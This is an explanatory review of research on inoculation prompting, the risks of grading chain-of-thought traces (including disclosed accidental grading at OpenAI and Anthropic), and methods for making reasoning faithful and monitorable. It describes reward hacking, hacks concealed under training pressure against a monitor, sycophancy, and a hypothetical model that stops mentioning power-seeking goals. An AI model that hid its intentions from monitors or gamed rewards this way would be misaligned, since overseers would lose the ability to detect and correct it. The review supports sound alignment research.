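If every training prompt requests the bad behaviour, the model never sees an example of how to behave without the request. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, add such examples with a method called stratified inoculation prompting. They take the 5% of examples that show only the wanted behaviour and repeat them until they make up a quarter of training. These examples get varied ordinary prompts, including some that forbid the bad behaviour, while the rest get the inoculation prompt, which requests it.

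They tested this in six settings, with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters trained on answers alone. In all six, the models showed the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts less often than models trained with standard inoculation, and on average they kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repeating the same clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so part of the gain must come from varying the prompts.

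Including bad examples among the clean ones made the unwanted behaviour noticeably more common, while leaving good examples among the inoculated ones did little harm. A developer should therefore call an example clean only when confident. The clean set can be small, because repeating 5% clean examples worked about as well as using 25% or 50% without repetition.

A user can still bring the behaviour back by asking for it. Africa and Holmes try to prevent this by replacing the English instruction with a new token that users can't type. They first train the token to represent the behaviour while the rest of the model stays fixed, then use it as the inoculation prompt and remove it before deployment. On tasks such as harmful advice, typing the English instruction led to misaligned answers 12% to 32% of the time after stratified inoculation, but at most 8% of the time after inoculation with the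 new token. The method failed for sycophancy and harassment, and one of the three models lost part of the wanted behaviour.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, 2026) gave a new token its meaning earlier, by training on documents about AIs that misbehave only when the token is present. In a 120-billion-parameter model, this reduced risky advice from 49% to 21% of answers, but ordinary inoculation prompting reduced it further. The method did not reliably help in models with 30 and 550 billion parameters, and prompts similar to those used in training still brought the behaviour back.

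Removing the token hides the behaviour without deleting it. When Africa and Holmes gave an attacker access to the weights, an automated search found prompts that restored much of the behaviour in two of the three models. The method therefore offers less protection for a model whose weights anyone can download.

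## Rewarding or penalising the text of the reasoning

A developer who trains a model with RL has to decide whether the grader sees only the answer or also the reasoning trace. The choice affects how much anyone can later learn by reading the traces. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used a language model to monitor a coding agent for reward hacking. The monitor did much better when it could read the agent's traces than when it saw only the actions and outputs. They also found that strong training pressure against such a monitor led to misbehaviour that the agent concealed.

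Suppose, for example, that a coding task has one wrong test, so only a hack can pass every test. One grader scores only the program, while another also subtracts 0.5 if the trace admits to a hack. The rewards below are made up, and the advantages follow from the GRPO formula.

| Attempt | Reward, program only | Advantage | Reward, program and trace | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks and admits it in the trace | 1 | +1 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
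| Hacks without admitting it | 1 | +1 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Writes an honest program | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Writes an honest program | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.90 |

With the penalty, training still favours hacking, but it reinforces undisclosed hacks five times as strongly as hacks disclosed in the trace. A larger penalty would remove the incentive for disclosed hacks and leave undisclosed ones with the highest reward. When the grader sees only the program, the reward doesn't favour one kind of hack over the other.

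For this reason, developers often hide the trace from the grader. OpenAI did so in the RL stage of deliberative alignment, and RECAP rewards only the final response. They want to protect two related properties, faithfulness and monitorability. Faithfulness is how accurately a trace reflects what produced the answer, and monitorability is how well a reader can use the trace to predict or detect what the model does.

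### Graders that saw traces by accident

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that graders had seen reasoning traces during the training of released models. OpenAI found its cases by building a system to detect such grading and running it on past training runs. The affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's RL training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, had read a draft of OpenAI's report.

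To look for damage, OpenAI compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the traces, and found no easily measurable difference. It also tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and the score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately graded various amounts of traces, and the features it measured in the traces did not change. In all but one of these experiments, it graded more traces than it had accidentally graded for any released model.

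Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern caused by the news of the grading. The tests make a large effect unlikely, but they could miss a small one. Graders with slightly different prompts already disagree, so the comparison can't rule out that seeing the trace changed 1% of the scores. The reviewer suggested a more useful figure, the average difference in reward with and without the trace, divided by the standard deviation of the reward.

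The tests could also miss an effect confined to rare but important traces. Redwood imagines a model that mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected traces and loses reward only in those traces. The model could learn to stop mentioning those goals while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. Redwood puts the chance that the grading suppressed such remarks at perhaps 3%. The traces would probably still reveal a harmful action if the model attempted one, but researchers would have lost evidence that it had such goals.

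In that scenario, the penalty would apply to 0.1% of 1.5% of attempts, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) If the whole run had ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, the penalised attempts would contain about 150 million tokens. Redwood argues that even a tiny fraction of such a run may involve more RL than almost any study of how quickly training damages monitorability. The lower figure weakens that argument, but OpenAI's experiments don't settle the question because they did not test whether models stop mentioning rare misaligned goals.

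Anthropic reported a larger exposure in its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning traces in about 8% of RL episodes, all of them in computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but says it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down.

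In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview solved mathematics problems equally well when a paraphrase replaced its own reasoning trace, so in mathematics it wasn't storing useful information in unusual wording. The test doesn't show whether the model leaves important considerations out of its trace.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two other cases. A separate error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to graders, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also been able to see Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear internally about whether to avoid this. In December 2025, Anthropic amended its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it was still avoiding training on the chain of thought. The 2026 errors show that such a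 policy also needs checks on what graders receive.

The larger error would have been easy to find. Redwood suggests reading exactly what the reward function received in 100 random samples. If 8% of samples contain a trace, the chance that none of the 100 does is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would find an error affecting 0.01% of samples only about 1% of the time. To find rare errors, a developer can automatically change only the trace in many samples and see whether the reward changes.

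In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its reasoning traces out of grading. OpenAI later disclosed an incident of its own, so a company that has reported none may just not have looked.

### The case for leaving traces alone and the case for shaping them

The strongest reason never to grade traces is that they are useful as evidence only if the developer hasn't trained them to look good. After such training, a trace with no sign of bad intent could mean that the model has none or that it has learned not to write about it. The accidents show how hard it is to tell afterwards which is true.

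The damage can also spread to later models. Developers often finetune a new model on transcripts from older ones, so it may learn to leave out the same things from its reasoning. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's training began with transcripts from earlier models, in a chain going back to models that had some incentive to minimise harmful content in their reasoning.

Supporters of shaping can reply that training affects a trace even if no grader sees it. SFT on example traces already determines much of what a model writes, and rewards for outputs can change the reasoning too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, mainly because they don't clearly separate thinking from output. Training the output would then also train the trace. Redwood considers the accidental grading a less important cause, and warns that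 focusing too much on preventing it could leave other causes unnoticed. Developers also have an ordinary safety reason to keep harmful instructions out of traces that users can read.

Penalising suspicious content in a reasoning trace encourages the model to leave it out, whereas rewarding the trace for describing the model's behaviour accurately encourages it to include unflattering facts. Even with the second kind of reward, the model could learn to satisfy the grader without being accurate in general.

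A developer who shapes reasoning traces can keep some monitors out of training and use them only for testing. Anthropic does this with its training monitors, alignment audits and deployment monitors. It still changes its training in response to what they find, so they are not completely independent of the training.

### Rewarding traces that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward traces for being informative about what the model would do in a slightly different situation. A second model, the simulator, reads a question along with the first model's trace and answer. It then predicts how the first model would answer an altered version of the question. If $x$, $r$ and $y$ are the original question, trace and answer, $x'$ is the altered question, $y'$ is the model's actual answer to it, and $g$ is the simulator,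 the trace gets the score

$$F=\mathbf{1}\left[g(x,r,y,x')=y'\right],$$

which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise.

In one example, a man says he will eat the last donut in the morning, but his wife eats it and then teases him about it. gpt-oss-120b has to decide whether her behaviour was morally unacceptable. The prompt ends with "I think the answer is no, but what do you think?" The model answers no when the prompt includes that line and yes when it doesn't.

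In the trace from before training, the model notes the user's opinion but justifies its answer on other grounds, that taking the donut was rude but minor. A reader would wrongly expect the same answer without the user's opinion. (Hase and Potts describe this trace as not mentioning the opinion, but the one they print does.) In the trace from after training, the model argues that the woman disregarded her husband's wishes and that the answer should be yes. It then says it will adjust its response to align with the user's view, and answers no. From this trace, the simulator can correctly predict that the model would answer yes without the opinion.

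The model is as sycophantic as before. The method rewards it for reporting the influence of the user's opinion, not for resisting it, so a developer who wants the model to ignore that opinion has to train for that separately.

#### How the training works

When a trace misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to state openly what influenced the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the faithful trace $r^+$ and its answer $y^+$ more likely and the unfaithful pair $r^-, y^-$ less likely, with the loss

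$$L=-R\log p_\theta(r^+,y^+\mid x)-0.4\,R\log\left(1-p_\theta(r^-,y^-\mid x)\right).$$

The weight $R$ depends on whether seeing the trace helped or misled the simulator, compared with seeing only the answer. The researchers repeat the process for up to six rounds, collecting new traces from the updated model each time.

They tried it in two settings. In the first, the original question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion or a leaked answer, and the altered question leaves it out. A monitor has to detect from the trace whether the cue changed the answer. The score is

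$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{TPR}\times(1-\text{FPR})},$$

where TPR is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches and FPR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. A model that always claimed to have followed the cue would score zero, because every uninfluenced answer would be a false alarm.

In the other setting, a language model writes related questions, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. The researchers keep only the questions that the simulator and the model being trained answer differently. The simulator therefore can't predict well by answering the question itself and has to rely on the trace.

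#### Large gains on cues, small ones elsewhere

With cues, the G-mean of gpt-oss-120b rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets covering logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, the monitor caught 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The low false-alarm rate shows that the model did not just learn to report being influenced whenever a cue was present. A monitor given only the answers did no better after training, so the improvement came from the traces.

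With the model-written questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the answers becoming more predictable, since a simulator without the trace also improved. Accuracy did not rise on general-knowledge questions, where knowing how a model reasoned about one fact may reveal little about which other facts it knows.

Hase and Potts also compared rewriting with RL alone, using the same measure of faithfulness. Rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while RL needed more than ten. On cues not seen in training, rewriting reached 81% and RL levelled off at around 67%. RL also lengthened the average trace from 137 to 187 words, while rewriting left it almost unchanged at 133. Instructing a model to be faithful was much less effective than training. Even with the best prompt, Qwen3-235B scored 25 points below the trained version.

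The improvement carried over to new cues and new subjects, but not to cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. The researchers also saw no transfer between the two settings. The model seems to have learned to report particular kinds of influence, rather than to describe its reasoning honestly in general. The cues are artificial, so the results don't show whether the same training would make an agent report sabotage or deception.

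### What happens when only answers earn rewards

Earlier studies had noticed that traces often become more monitorable early in ordinary RL, even without a reward for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that the gain depends on the training data. They trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, using GRPO and rewarding only correct answers and format. They then added hints to test questions and had another model judge from the trace whether the hint had affected the answer. They scored monitorability as the square of the G-mean, which ranges from 0 to 1.

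The table shows the average gains of the two models on science, code and some general questions. The early gain is the best improvement in the first 300 training steps, and the late gain is the change from that peak by step 800.

| Training data | Early gain | Late gain |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
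| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Picking the best of several checkpoints makes the early gains look larger than they are, because random variation alone would produce some improvement. The differences between datasets are more informative. Training on mixed data produced the largest late gain, while training on science data made the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning traces harder to monitor on code and on a test of deliberate underperformance.

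Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. After training on the other three kinds of data, the larger model reached a peak score of 0.54, and a further stage on instruction following raised this to 0.64. The same stage raised the smaller model's peak from 0.42 to 0.57. It also brought the total to 1,200 steps, compared with 800 for the other runs, so longer training may account for part of the gain.

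The correlation between performance and monitorability was weak and sometimes negative. Instruction-following training, for example, made the smaller model's traces more monitorable but lowered its performance. In runs on mathematics, raising the response limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens slightly improved performance but lowered the average monitorability score from 0.36 to 0.29. Training on very hard problems led to a score of 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy ones.

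Xiong and colleagues also found that monitorability tended to rise as responses became less varied and as the models gave more weight to the prompt while writing the trace and the answer. It did not rise as the models gave more weight to the trace while writing the answer. They warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability, because a trace can mention a hint from the prompt without influencing the answer. To check, they replaced the conclusion of a trace and observed whether the answer changed with it. This measure mostly agreed with the hint test for the larger model, but less consistently for the smaller one.

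### Correct answers that contradict their traces

RL on answers can also make a model's trace agree less often with its answer. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, on counting and spatial questions. They rewarded it for the right answer and format. Accuracy rose, but the share of responses in which the trace and the answer agreed generally fell, even on ordinary questions. They call this agreement faithfulness, but a trace can agree with an answer without having led to it.

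They added captions and openings, some right and others wrong, to some of the training questions so that the model had to check them against the image. This made the model much more robust to misleading captions but did not stop the decline in consistency. Consistency improved when they instead gave credit only if the answer was correct and the trace supported it.

Combining the two remedies worked badly. Following a correct caption or opening was the easiest way to get the full reward, so the model learned to do that instead of spotting the wrong ones. Peng and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on safe openings. The VLM results also varied between repeated runs, sometimes more than between datasets.

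*Reasoning Through Chess* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2025) compares two ways of finetuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before RL. One training set consisted mainly of the single best move in each position, and the other mainly of the best sequence of four to six moves by both players, followed by an estimate of how the position would change. Both sets gave the chess engine's moves without explanation, but they also contained some other chess data, including written reasoning. RL then rewarded correct answers.

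| Measure | Single best moves | Move sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning quality before RL (1–10) | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Reasoning quality after RL (1–10) | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Quality of chosen move after RL (0–1) | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Best of five moves identified after RL (%) | 60 | 57 |
| Moves in the trace that were legal, before RL (%) | 48 | 48 |
| Moves in the trace that were legal, after RL (%) | 83 | 88 |

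The model trained on single moves played slightly better than the one trained on sequences, but its final move was often unrelated to its trace. Its traces had still become more factual, in that they mentioned far fewer illegal moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that it had learned to choose a move without verbal reasoning and then wrote a justification for it. Training on sequences may have taught the other model how a position develops, which it could use in a written trace.

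The contrast is less certain than it appears from these two runs. In smaller runs, with a quarter as much SFT data and half as many RL samples, reasoning quality also fell after training on sequences, from 5.6 to 3.5 with the mixed data and from 5.0 to 2.4 with the less varied data. The quality score also combines faithfulness with how effective and efficient the reasoning is. However, a third large run, trained on single moves and then on sequences, kept a quality score of 5.3 and played best overall. Developers may therefore be able to keep traces and answers connected without giving up accuracy.

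### Why one score isn't enough

The maze models trained with RL solved more mazes, but a smaller share of their correct answers had valid traces, so accuracy isn't a reliable measure of the quality of the reasoning. Robustness isn't a reliable measure either, because among the existing vision-language models that Zhao and colleagues tested, those that best resisted a wrong opening were also the most inconsistent. They often accepted the false claim in the trace and then gave the correct answer.

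The question about twelve pens at £2 for three shows how one property can hold without another. Suppose the user adds "I think it's £24", and the model would answer £8 without this remark.

| Trace | Answer | Correct despite the remark | Trace and answer agree | Reader can tell whether the remark mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets at £2 make £8, whatever the user thinks. | £8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
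| Twelve pens at £2 each cost £24. | £24 | No | Yes | No |
| I get £8, but I'll go with the user's £24. | £24 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Twelve pens at £2 each cost £24. | £8 | Yes | No | No |

The first and last responses get the same accuracy score. The second response passes a check for agreement between trace and answer, although its trace hides the reason for the mistake. The third response is wrong but shows exactly what went wrong, and Hase and Potts reward this behaviour.

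Each property therefore needs its own test. Measuring accuracy requires only the right answer, while measuring consistency requires comparing the trace with the model's answer. Measuring robustness requires adding misleading material and checking accuracy again. To test whether a trace reveals an influence, a researcher runs the question with and without that influence, then checks whether the trace accounts for any change. A good result covers only the influences tested, and Qwen3-235B's poor results on evidence against an answer show how easily a narrow set of cues could give the wrong impression.
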